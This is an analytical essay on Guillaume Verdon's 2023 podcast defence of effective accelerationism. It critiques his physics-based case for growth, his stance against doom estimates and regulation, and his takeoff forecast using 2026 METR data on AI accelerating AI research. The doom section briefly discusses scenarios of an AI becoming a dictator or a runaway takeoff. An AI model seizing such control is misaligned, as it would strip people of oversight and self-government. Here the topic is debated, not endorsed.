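# Guillaume Verdon's defence of effective accelerationism on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023)

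## Who Verdon is and how the interview came about

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose supporters believe faster technological growth, especially in artificial intelligence, is the right course for civilization. Guillaume Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist from Montreal, co-founded it in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. The podcaster Lex Fridman released a nearly three-hour conversation with him on 29 December 2023, four weeks after Forbes revealed that he ran the Beff Jezos account on X.

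Summaries of e/acc differ on how much its supporters would give up for speed. In the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman described it as the view that rapid technological progress is the ethically best course for humanity. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, described it more harshly as progress "at nearly any cost". Verdon disputes the harsher version and complained to Fridman that he and his allies "get painted as reckless" (0:36:57). One of the movement's early posts, which Fridman read aloud, sets four goals for humanity: to harness more energy, in the short term through nuclear fission; to adopt policies that favour population and economic growth; to build artificial general intelligence; and to develop the transport to spread beyond the Earth. These goals rest on an argument that physics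 favours growth.

The label caught on among people with money and influence. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among its admirers, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online names. Andreessen also called the Beff Jezos account a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

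The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and that funds much of the work on the dangers of AI. Verdon and his allies insult people who fear an AI catastrophe as "doomers" and people who want AI slowed as "decels", short for deceleration. "Decel" is also a poor description, since many of the people called this want faster progress in nearly everything except AI.

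The quarrel turned bitter in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. It took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board said Altman had not been candid with it, but two of the directors who then lost their seats had ties to EA, and e/acc supporters blamed EA. Verdon told Fridman, "We almost lost OpenAI to this ideology" (0:33:20).

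### The physicist and the account

Verdon went into theoretical physics to find a theory of everything. He studied black holes, and through the question of how they store information he became interested in quantum computers, which calculate using the fragile states of matter at very small scales. He came to specialise in quantum machine learning, which means training AI models on quantum computers. At the University of Waterloo, he and some colleagues started TensorFlow Quantum, a software library that combines quantum programs with ordinary neural networks. He later worked at Google and at X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

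After about eight years, Verdon lost patience with quantum computing, whose timelines, he said, "were starting to look like nuclear fusion" (1:17:43). The obstacle was noise from stray heat and radiation, which disturbs quantum states. A quantum computer therefore has to keep detecting and correcting errors, and for most AI work that overhead cancels out the gain. Verdon's company, Extropic, tries to use the noise. An ordinary chip spends energy holding each bit at 0 or 1, whereas Extropic's circuits let heat flip the bits at random and control only the probability of each value. The chip can then draw random samples directly from a probability distribution the programmer sets. Generative AI models need many such samples, so he thinks this hardware could run them on far less energy.

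To launch his start-up, Verdon left his job, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors. The newsletter writer Deana says he funded the company with profits from NFTs, a kind of digital collectible.

He opened the anonymous account in the same period. He told Fridman that his aim at first was to escape the pressure of answering for every word under his own name. In late 2021 and early 2022 he saw pessimism about technology spreading online and decided to counter it with a different mood. He wrote the manifesto with the owner of another account, @bayeslord, who was still anonymous when the episode came out. Studio Dirt dates the movement's main texts on Substack, a newsletter platform, to July 2022.

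Verdon said he began by treating Beff as a character, taking his own thoughts and making them "a bit more extreme" (2:41:01). People who met him told him that he simply was Beff. He said the two had begun to merge in his mind before Forbes publicly linked them, and had fully merged by the time of the interview. This makes it hard to dismiss Beff's posts as a performance, though it is unclear which of them he would defend word for word.

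### The Forbes article and the dispute over it

Forbes published its article on the evening of Friday 1 December 2023, under the reporter Emily Baker-White's byline. The reporters had matched details of Verdon's life and work with those of the owner of the Beff Jezos account. According to Fridman's description, which Verdon confirmed, they settled the identification by comparing recordings of Verdon's talks with recordings of Beff Jezos speaking in live audio sessions on X. Verdon added that they had combed through company filings with the US securities regulator and looked at his private Facebook account.

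The magazine named him on the grounds of public interest. In a furious article the next day, Pirate Wires (2023) reported that, according to Baker-White's emails, she had discussed the matter with her editors and they had reached that judgment. Verdon thought the decision was about the size of his audience, because his account had just passed 50,000 followers. "So where do we draw the line?" he asked (0:22:53).

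By Verdon's own account, a first reporter had only some of the pieces on the Thursday of that week. Forbes then pooled its notes and contacted his investors, who called him to ask what he planned to do. He said this was the part that frightened him, because investors are the nearest thing the founder of a young company has to a boss. To get ahead of the story, he confirmed that he was Beff Jezos and gave Forbes an interview. Extropic also announced itself and its $14.1 million of seed funding earlier than planned, because "we got our hand forced" (2:14:12). Accounts of the interview differ. Pirate Wires described a man speaking under extreme emotional duress, while Deana described him as in on the joke, calling himself a "gentle Canadian" and cheerfully admitting that Beff was over the top. A week later he told his side in an episode of the podcast Upstream, *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc,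 and why crypto will save AI* (2023), in which @bayeslord also took part under that pseudonym.

Verdon argued against "doxxing", the publication of someone's private details against their will, partly on the grounds that anonymity helps people think freely. He said that people who watch their words come to watch their thoughts as well, and that the account had "unclamped some variables in my brain" (0:08:57). It also let readers judge his ideas without regard to his job or record. He argued most forcefully that anonymity protected him from people with power. The account had accused the leading AI companies of backing regulation that would shut out competitors, and it could do so safely only while nobody knew whom to pressure. Executives, he said, "know where to apply pressure to silence me" (0:24:00).

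The fear is reasonable in general, and an employee of one of those companies would have had much more to lose than Verdon did. Little suggests that it came true in his case. Studio Dirt put his following at 67,100 soon after the article appeared, he went on posting, and his company became better known. His wish to have ideas judged apart from their author also seems odd in hindsight, since he relied on his credentials more than once in the episode. For instance, when he argued that a superhuman AI would struggle to master matter at the nanoscale, he cited his nearly ten years of applying AI to such problems (2:25:09).

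Fridman asked what would stop one person from running an army of accounts with language models behind them if platforms protect anonymity. Verdon answered that platforms should certify which accounts belong to humans, without naming them, and label the bots as bots. He argued that bots should have free speech too, because AI systems would eventually "make good points about how to steer systems in our civilization" (0:29:42). But whoever runs the certification scheme gains some of the leverage over speakers that Verdon wanted to deny to everyone.

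Some of Verdon's firmest opponents objected to Forbes revealing his identity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and thinks Verdon's programme would probably kill everyone, told Forbes to stop and defended the use of lasting pseudonyms that build their own reputations. He had seen nobody defend the magazine's decision. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to effective altruism whose surname The New York Times had once proposed to print, objected even more strongly.

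Verdon's possible financial interest in AI policy justifies the article better than the follower count does. While he was building a company to sell AI hardware, he was campaigning against restrictions on AI from an account that readers could not connect with him. Knowing this does not refute his arguments, but it helps a reader see where to check them more carefully. His politics and his product overlap several times in the episode. He said the industry was dangerously dependent on Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and on a few suppliers behind it, and he offered Extropic's new kind of chip as his own answer (0:45:35). Fridman asked what the company was building and how it hired, but never whether it gave Verdon a stake in the policies he was defending.

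That stake has since grown. In 2026 Extropic announced its first production-scale chip, the Z1, with server cards due in early access in 2027, according to its *Thermodynamic Hardware*. That July it signed what Extropic (2026) describes as a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. If the award goes through, the government will take a non-controlling minority stake in the company, under the terms in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. Verdon told Fridman in 2023 that he wanted "separation of AI and state" (0:40:54).

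### What the episode contains

Fridman and Verdon first discuss Verdon's two identities, the physics behind e/acc and the Forbes affair. They then spend about 37 minutes on AI (0:36 to 1:13), covering regulation, monopoly, merging with machines and the chance of catastrophe. After more than half an hour on quantum computing, aliens and black holes, Fridman returns to e/acc, its humour, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Extropic and effective altruism. The last 18 minutes cover Verdon's working day (ideally noon to four in the morning), weightlifting, advice for the young, death and the meaning of life. The quantum physics section and these last 18 minutes together take up almost 30 per cent of the running time. The timestamps in the outline on the episode's page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Guillaume Verdon*, are about seven minutes later than those in the transcript.

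Fridman is a friendly interviewer and enjoyed the joke. He had spoken to Jeff Bezos just before, and said the pairing was deliberate. He does raise objections, often by quoting other people. He read out four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers and asked whether Verdon agreed with any. Verdon called a fixed share of research budgets for safety arbitrary, predicted that outside auditors would appear without being forced on anyone, and moved on to his fear of an alliance between government and the big AI companies. Verdon did not respond to a third proposal, that companies must adopt safety measures once they find dangerous capabilities in a model, and Fridman did not go back to it. The whole exchange took less than four minutes. This happens often enough that the episode is much more useful as a statement of Verdon's beliefs than as a test of them.

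### Memes, irony and the question of a cult

Verdon said that e/acc grew "under the radar" in its early days because it looked like a joke (1:58:25). He and his allies hid what they took to be deep truths inside absurd posts, because they thought serious people could not argue with a cartoon frog without losing their dignity. They designed the posts to suit the algorithms that decide what users see, and he spoke of "high memetic fitness packets of information", meaning messages built to be copied.

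Verdon also cared about spreading the movement's ideas because he holds that optimism and pessimism are both hyperstitions, beliefs that become more likely to come true because people hold them. On this view, someone who expects a better future will work to build it, so spreading optimism itself helps advance the movement's aims.

The method is hard to reconcile with his defence of anonymity. He wanted a marketplace in which people weigh ideas on their merits, but a post designed to spread succeeds by being funny or infuriating, whether or not it is true. Irony also lets its author claim that any criticized statement was a joke. Fridman asked whether humour lowers the rigour of debate, and Verdon largely agreed that it does. He said that X rewards polarization and that e/acc had been "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that a proper conversation could follow (1:59:47). He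 thought the movement was now large enough for serious debates.

When Fridman asked whether e/acc was to some degree a cult, Verdon replied, "Define cult?" (1:55:01). Fridman meant groupthink, where an attractive idea can get everyone chanting the same thing. Verdon answered that the movement was fun and rebellious, and that its members spoke of thermodynamics as their god and sometimes did "cult-like things", but that it had no robes or ceremonies. He added that e/acc has no formal organisation and encourages defectors, whereas cults punish them. Anyone may leave or start a variant, as Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had just done with a more cautious version called d/acc.

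That is a fair answer to a charge of coercion, but a weaker one to a charge of groupthink, which can develop without formal membership. Verdon also showed little welcome to dissenters outside the movement. A few minutes earlier, he had described its opponents' ideas as a "decel mind virus complex" (1:53:59). In the same passage, he said he also wanted many variants of e/acc because they would make it "very hard to pinpoint and stop".

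## Verdon's argument from physics that civilization should grow

Verdon's case for growth begins with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Living things run on free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as that in sunlight or food. As they use it, they release heat into their surroundings, a process called dissipation. The heat adds to entropy, which is roughly how spread out energy and matter are. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy must rise, so a living thing can keep its own parts in order only by adding more disorder to its surroundings.

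None of that is controversial. Verdon extends it from living bodies to whole civilizations, and then to what people ought to do. He never lays the argument out in one place on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but it has five steps:

1. Life captures free energy and dissipates it. Verdon calls life "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy" (0:10:23), and points out that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass.
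2. Matter tends to settle into forms that do this well. Verdon says that paths leading to more capture and more dissipation are "exponentially more likely" (0:10:23), and he credits the idea to the physicist Jeremy England.
3. Civilization continues the same process. People, technology, capital and ideas all shape one another, and together they make up what Verdon calls the techno-capital machine, which adapts and grows as life does.
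4. Physics therefore favours the growth of civilization, so the future will be "better and grander statistically" (0:14:58).
5. The process "is good and we should keep it going" (1:49:43).

The movement's founders had already made this case in writing. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) described evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of one physical process, and urged readers to follow the "will of the universe". They also cited a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that a population's average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within it. From this they concluded that a society should protect variety in companies, ideas and technologies, and distrust central control. But Fisher meant fitness as success in reproducing, so one cannot infer from his theorem whether the winners will be good to live with. Verdon has kept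 to this argument. A later interview with him on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, has a chapter of nearly 23 minutes called "EAC Physics Framework".

Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they use. A Type I civilization uses as much power as the sunlight that reaches its planet, a Type II uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III uses that of its galaxy. The scale is logarithmic, so each level requires enormously more power than the one before. Humanity uses less than a thousandth of what Type I requires.

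### Why growth would need promoting

If physics favours growth, it is unclear why anyone needs to campaign for it. Verdon's answer is hyperstition, the self-fulfilling power of belief, which is also why he wants to spread optimism. On his account, physics sets only the probability of growth, and that probability depends partly on what people expect. This is why he calls the "doom mindset" a destructive force and wants the techno-capital machine "to hyperstitiously engineer its own growth" (1:48:20).

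The answer is coherent, since physics could favour growth and still leave people some control over its pace. But it weakens the appeal to physics. If a wave of pessimism on social media can stall growth, the thermodynamic pull must be weak over the decades that people plan for, whatever it does over billions of years. Hyperstition also gives believers a reason to overstate the odds of growth, because it implies that overstating them helps bring growth about. Readers have to go back to England's papers to find out how strongly physics favours growth.

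### What Jeremy England showed

England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. In simplified form it is:

P(i→j) / P(j→i) = exp(Q/kT)

Here i and j are two arrangements of some matter in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature. P(i→j) is the probability that matter starting in arrangement i ends up in j within a set time, and P(j→i) is the probability of the reverse change. Q is the heat that the change from i to j releases into the surroundings, T is their absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The product kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. Treating Q as a fixed amount for each change is a simplification, because Q varies from one microscopic path to another. The exact relation uses an average over those paths. If an outside force drives the matter, P(j→i) is the probability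 of the reverse change with the drive also running backwards.

The relation quantifies how releasing more heat makes a change harder to undo. A familiar example is a billiard ball that rolls to a stop. It warms the table slightly, and the warm table will essentially never push the ball back to where it started. But the relation only compares a change with its own reverse, so it does not by itself predict which of two different changes matter will undergo.

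England (2012) applied this reasoning to a dividing bacterium in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which a journal published the following year. Two bacteria almost never turn back into one bacterium and its food, so the division must release at least a certain amount of heat. He estimated how unlikely the reversal is from a division time of 20 minutes and the average lifetime of the bonds that hold proteins together, about 600 years. The minimum heat came to roughly 85 kT for each such bond in the cell. The gut bacterium *E. coli* releases about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum.

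This result sets the minimum heat a replicator must release, given how fast it grows and how durable it is. England admired *E. coli* for releasing little more than that minimum. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived the relation by a different route in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. One consequence, in his summary, is that a replicator that dissipates more can potentially grow faster. That helps Verdon a little, since a replicator that could not dissipate energy could not grow. But greater dissipation only permits faster growth and does not drive it.

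To get from there to "exponentially more likely", one has to compare two outcomes. Suppose that matter starting in arrangement i can end up in either j or m. Applying the relation to each and dividing one by the other gives:

P(i→j) / P(i→m) = [P(j→i) / P(m→i)] × exp[(Qj − Qm)/kT]

If the journey to j releases 10 kT of heat and the journey to m releases 5 kT, the extra heat favours j by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. This is the exponential advantage Verdon has in mind, and it would make j the more likely outcome if the two return journeys were equally likely. But suppose the return from m has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the return from j has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is 10,000 times smaller. The chance of reaching m is then about 15 per cent and the chance of reaching j about 0.2 per cent, so j is about 67 times less likely even though it releases twice the heat.

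A change that is hard to reverse can also be less likely to happen in the first place, usually because a barrier between the two arrangements slows change in both directions. A log would release a lot of heat if it burned, but it can lie on a woodpile for years if nothing ignites it. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), the paper the e/acc founders rely on, addresses this explicitly by splitting the relative likelihood of two outcomes into separate terms. One term counts the microscopic arrangements that fit each outcome, another captures the barriers, and the rest cover the average heat released and how much it fluctuates. More heat makes an outcome more likely only if the other terms stay the same, a condition Verdon leaves out.

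England further suggested that the condition might often hold, an idea he named dissipative adaptation. Matter made of many particles has so many possible arrangements that a large and varied group of them may be about equally easy to reach. Within that group, the most likely outcomes would be those the matter reached by absorbing and dissipating unusually large amounts of energy. Energy from outside lifts the matter over a barrier, and if that energy then escapes as heat, it cannot carry the matter back. As these changes accumulate, the matter comes to look as if something had fitted it to its energy source.

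In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, England (2015) called the assumption about equal access a speculative hypothesis that experimenters must test system by system, but he cited some encouraging cases. In one, 40 metal beads in oil under a strong voltage gathered into branching shapes that dissipated energy faster than their random starting positions had. In another, silver nanoparticles under a laser formed clumps whose response to light had shifted towards the laser's wavelength. He thought the silver result could count as tentative support.

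England also warned that a history of absorbing energy does not guarantee that matter will go on absorbing it. A singer's note can make a wine glass vibrate until it breaks, and the shards then absorb very little. For this reason, he wrote, nobody can assume that dissipation always increases over time. Verdon's fourth step depends on something close to that assumption, so this warning matters more for e/acc than any of the experiments.

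### From molecules to civilizations

Verdon also tends to treat heavy dissipation as a sign that a living system is working well. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested that idea on mathematical models of three biological systems. The first was kinesin, a protein that uses the fuel molecule ATP to carry cargo inside cells. As they raised the ATP concentration across the range typical of cells, from 1 to 10 units, dissipation kept rising, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 and then fell. A model of a daily body clock kept time most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In a model of how senses adapt to a steady stimulus, more dissipation did not generally bring greater precision. Barriers and other factors unrelated to heat also mattered. These results contradict any general rule that burning more energy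 makes life function better. However, they come from models and concern how well something works, not how likely it is to exist, so they don't refute England's relation.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, directly challenges e/acc's use of England's work. It accepts his derivation but questions whether anyone could use it to predict that life or civilization will spread. The Earth fits England's assumptions because sunlight supplies it with energy and it releases heat into cold space. But bare rock also turns sunlight into heat. Mercury is lifeless, yet it absorbs and dissipates about as much solar energy in total as the Earth, because it is much smaller but much closer to the Sun. The two planets differ in their chemistry and history, which enter England's equation through terms that nobody can calculate, so scientists still have to study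 a planet itself to find out whether it will develop life.

The theory does not apply to the universe as a whole, since no known outside source of energy drives it. If entropy production were the test, life would hardly count, because black holes hold vastly more entropy than stars, planets and living things put together. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a Type III civilization that keeps two black holes from merging in order to save an inhabited system. It would prevent more entropy than it could produce in the present age of the universe. The example is fair to use against Verdon, even if it seems far-fetched, because he told Fridman that "the universe wants to produce more entropy" (0:12:53).

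One reader of the essay objected that it had picked its examples unfairly, and that the balance could still favour life in a smaller region with the right boundary. That is reasonable, and it may be part of how life began. But Verdon needs a theory that shows where civilization as a whole is heading, and one that works only for well-chosen regions cannot do that.

The best support for his third step is historical. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, observed that human societies have always used and dissipated more energy as they grew more sophisticated, even while they became more efficient. He thought this fitted England's picture "at least crudely". On whether a general law of thermodynamics explains the trend, he wrote, "Who knows". The trend is real and Verdon is entitled to cite it, but it is an economic trend that people could change, unlike a law of physics.

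### Whether physics can make growth good

Even if physics did favour growth, it would not follow that growth is good. Philosophers trace this gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI-safety company, later pressed Verdon on it in a debate. Physics and biology favour many things that people rightly fight, and for most of history these included the death of a large share of children.

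Verdon came closest to an answer when he compared thermodynamics with gravity, which holds whether or not people believe in it. He said e/acc was only trying to "chart a path forward given this fundamental truth" (2:31:12). The comparison is partly right, because a person designing a bridge has to respect gravity. But gravity does not determine where the bridge should go, and it gives nobody a reason to fall. The comparison also implies that growth is unavoidable, since a person thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to accelerate. If people can choose to slow AI down, as Verdon fears they will, then growth is not a law of that kind.

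Verdon has other reasons for growth, and some are better than his argument from physics. He told Fridman that people should spread life beyond the Earth because "that's the process that brought us here" (1:46:15). This appeal to gratitude is weak, since wars and famines also helped to bring us here. He said that people cooperate more when the pie is growing than when they have to divide a shrinking one. He also cited a duty to the larger number of future people that a bigger civilization could support, an argument many effective altruists would recognise as their own. Finally, he said that anyone who cherishes consciousness must help it expand, because "the options are to grow or die" (0:49:37).

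That last argument avoids Hume's gap because it starts from something Verdon values and concerns how to preserve it. Its weak point is the claim that there are only two options. Thermodynamics requires a living thing to keep taking in free energy, but not to take in more every year. An adult human body uses energy at a fairly steady rate for decades. Verdon is right that a civilization confined to the Earth will eventually die, because the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable. But people have hundreds of millions of years to leave, so this has very little bearing on how fast anyone should build AI now.

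Cancer is the standard counterexample. A tumour captures free energy, multiplies and adapts, but nobody thinks a doctor should help it. One reader commenting on the founders' 2022 notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is to recycle her nutrients. Adams and Hoffman (2024) discussed the objection for six minutes, under the heading "Cancer Also Grows?", in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, a February episode of the podcast Bankless.

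An e/acc supporter could reply that a tumour ends its own growth by killing its host, whereas e/acc is about the long-run growth of the whole system. That reply works for most tumours, but cells from the cancer that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951 are still multiplying in laboratories around the world, and their continued growth did not make the disease any better for her. A tumour is bad because of what it does to the patient. A supporter of growth who accepts this is no longer judging growth by its amount and must ask what the growth is for.

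### Energy or happiness as the measure of good

Verdon would have e/acc measure progress by energy, which he calls an objective quantity "that cannot be gamed" (2:29:54). He rejects economic output as a measure because the value of money keeps changing. In his view, e/acc and EA are both trying to do good but disagree about the "loss function", a machine learning term for the number a model is trained to minimize. He says that EA counts "hedons", or units of pleasure, with suffering as negative. He thinks this leads people astray. They might devote themselves to the pain of farmed shrimp or settle for wireheading, which means stimulating pleasure directly in the brain and doing nothing else.

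The wireheading worry is serious. A reader of the LessWrong essay made the similar point that Leonardo da Vinci would surely have refused a harmless drug that made him happier but stopped him working. Many effective altruists share the worry and value things besides pleasure. But a fault in the happiness measure is not evidence for the energy measure. Someone replying to that reader pointed out that energy use is a poor guide to worth whether or not pleasure is all that matters.

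Energy is easier to measure than happiness, but it is also very easy to game, since anyone could raise the total by burning oil in a desert. Another comment under the essay compared the measure to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, when each line is a burden. Energy is likewise something a civilization uses up, and the point is what it gets in return. A city that switched to more efficient light bulbs would have the same light and a lower score. Verdon's own company hopes to run AI models on far less energy than today's chips need, and by his measure that would count as progress only if people then used more energy on something else than the new chips saved. Judging by history, they might, but it is strange that a better chip would not count as an improvement until they did.

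The energy measure would rank two imaginary worlds as equal if both used as much power as a Type I civilization. In one, billions of people live long and interesting lives. In the other, machines mine, compute and build more machines, and nothing feels anything. Almost everyone would choose the first, and Verdon probably would too, since he told Fridman that part of e/acc is to appreciate "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe" (0:49:37).

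Verdon's written answer is that a world without consciousness could not last. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders claimed that "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but feel nothing, would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. A commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identified this claim as a central crux and insisted that Verdon does care about consciousness. Both remarks seem right. If conscious minds always win, then pursuing energy would also produce consciousness, and the two measures would rarely conflict. But the founders gave no argument for the claim beyond suggesting that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough, and England's equations do not refer to consciousness. The answer also works only by treating consciousness as what is valuable and energy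 as a proxy for it.

Fridman also said he grew sceptical whenever someone tried to reduce human civilization to an equation, and asked whether people should be wary of "the tyranny of an equation" (2:30:42). Verdon replied that the equation was not rigid. He called it "a statistical statement about the future" (2:31:12), a kind of average of averages, which left individuals free to go their own way. That would answer a charge of determinism, but Fridman had asked whether a single number should decide what people aim for. Verdon had introduced energy as a goal a minute earlier, and he now defended it as a forecast.

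## Verdon's case against doom estimates and safety regulation

Verdon treats his claim about growth as a forecast, but he was much less willing to accept other people's forecasts about AI. When Fridman asked for his p(doom), the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans, he gave no number and called it "a very sloppy calculation" (0:58:16). His complaint is partly about psychology and partly about chaos. On psychology, he argued that evolution favoured ancestors who dwelt on danger, so people picture frightening futures more readily than pleasant ones, and anxious people do so all day.

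### Chaos and the probability of doom

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how quickly they separate. An initial error δ₀ grows over time t to roughly:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × exp(λt)

Verdon described how small errors grow in a forecast: "A bit of fuzz becomes a lot of fuzz" (0:59:40). Suppose the error doubles every day and a forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times larger than the initial one. The forecast stays useful for about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more accurately adds only ten more days.

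Verdon is right about detailed forecasts, but errors stop growing once they are as large as the range of states the system visits, and that range can be predictable. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Montreal on 14 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The same is true of Verdon's own example, Google's quantum supremacy experiment. He said the biggest supercomputers could not estimate the individual probabilities of the chip's outputs. Physicists could still predict the overall spread of those probabilities, and the team relied on that prediction to check that the chip worked.

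Verdon's argument from physics is a broad forecast about a chaotic system, so if chaos rules out forecasts of catastrophe, it also rules out his forecast of growth.

A better complaint is that climatologists have long records and tested models, while nobody has either for superhuman AI. Someone who gives a 15 per cent chance of doom is reporting a judgment, and the difference between 15 and 20 means little. Fridman mentioned that respondents to a poll he had posted the day before were split between thinking doom very likely and thinking it very unlikely. That supports Verdon's doubts about precision, but not knowing the odds is no reason to settle on a low number. Fridman replied that people can still reason from geopolitics, human nature and earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons.

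Verdon said he asks the people he calls doomers to trace a chain of events leading to catastrophe and give each step a probability, and that he usually finds a link that is very unlikely or physically impossible. This is useful, but it can mislead. A chain of five steps, each with a 60 per cent chance, has only about an 8 per cent chance of completing. If there were ten independent chains like it, the chance that at least one completed would be about 55 per cent. Real routes to disaster overlap, so the true figure would differ, but refuting them one at a time is still a poor guide to the total risk.

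He also joked that anyone who could forecast this well would be "very rich trading on the stock market" (1:00:40). However, a trader who correctly bet on human extinction would not survive to collect the winnings.

After declining to estimate p(doom), Verdon named AI-backed tyranny as "one of the biggest existential risks" (1:02:25) and gave it "a much higher likelihood" than scenarios he traced to the Terminator films (1:03:23). He can rank two dangers without putting numbers on them, but this is reasoning from history and human nature, which is what Fridman had just proposed. The historical record is evidence that tyranny is common, but not that a new kind of danger is rare, just as the record up to 1938 was no evidence that nuclear weapons were unlikely. Past tyrannies also ended, and a tyranny that counts as an existential risk would have to be close to permanent, which is unprecedented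 too.

Fridman then asked whether the AI itself might become the dictator. Verdon thought a single controlling intelligence would work badly. If 10,000 employees all reported to one chief executive, he said, even an AI in that job would struggle to combine everything they knew, which is why companies and living things use layers of control. An inefficient dictatorship can still last for decades, though, so his point may be true only of efficiency, and an AI that needed layers could fill them with copies of itself. Fridman seemed to notice this weakness in the argument, and said he hoped there was no way of failing "unique to AGI versus humans" (1:12:04), since Verdon was mostly describing human systems.

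### Takeoff and the cost of learning about the world

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. Fridman raised the concern that this could lead to a monopoly, since a company that made a big leap in secret could "run away with it" (0:42:01).

Verdon answered by distinguishing two growth curves. If capability x grows at a rate proportional to itself (dx/dt = kx), it doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. If it grows at a rate proportional to its square (dx/dt = kx²), each doubling takes half as long as the last, and x reaches infinity in a finite time. Verdon rejected the second curve and expected "one big exponential" (0:42:35), driven by the people and money that success attracts.

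An exponential can still be very steep. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracked the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete half the time. They measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. This "time horizon" now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach as much as 27 hours.

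Equal multiples on this scale do not always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with each multiple of task length, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks cannot explain the recent gains.

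The more serious doubt is about which tasks the figures cover. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data on how AI companies use their own models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. So models do far worse on messy work than on tidy tests, though they are improving at both.

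Whether AI speeds up the development of better AI matters even more for takeoff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the coming year.

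Doubling the pace of AI progress is more impressive than it sounds, as Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her simple model, capability depends on computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay fixed, tripling the output of ideas takes nine times the labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and staff there informally put it at about twelvefold.

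These findings weaken Verdon's forecast of one big exponential, because the rate of growth has risen. They don't establish runaway growth, since the rise could be a move from one exponential to a steeper one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling refutes the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel any gain from extra labour. He adds that such a shortage could limit progress later, and that self-accelerating progress "still could go either way".

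The findings also bear on Verdon's claim that fear distorts forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are among the forecasters most worried about AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all moved the likely arrival of superhuman AI researchers to 2027 because of METR's estimate. Even the forecaster who expected it soonest had previously given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. A shift that large supports Verdon's view that such forecasts are fragile. But these forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve, whereas Verdon would predict that worried forecasters overestimate it.

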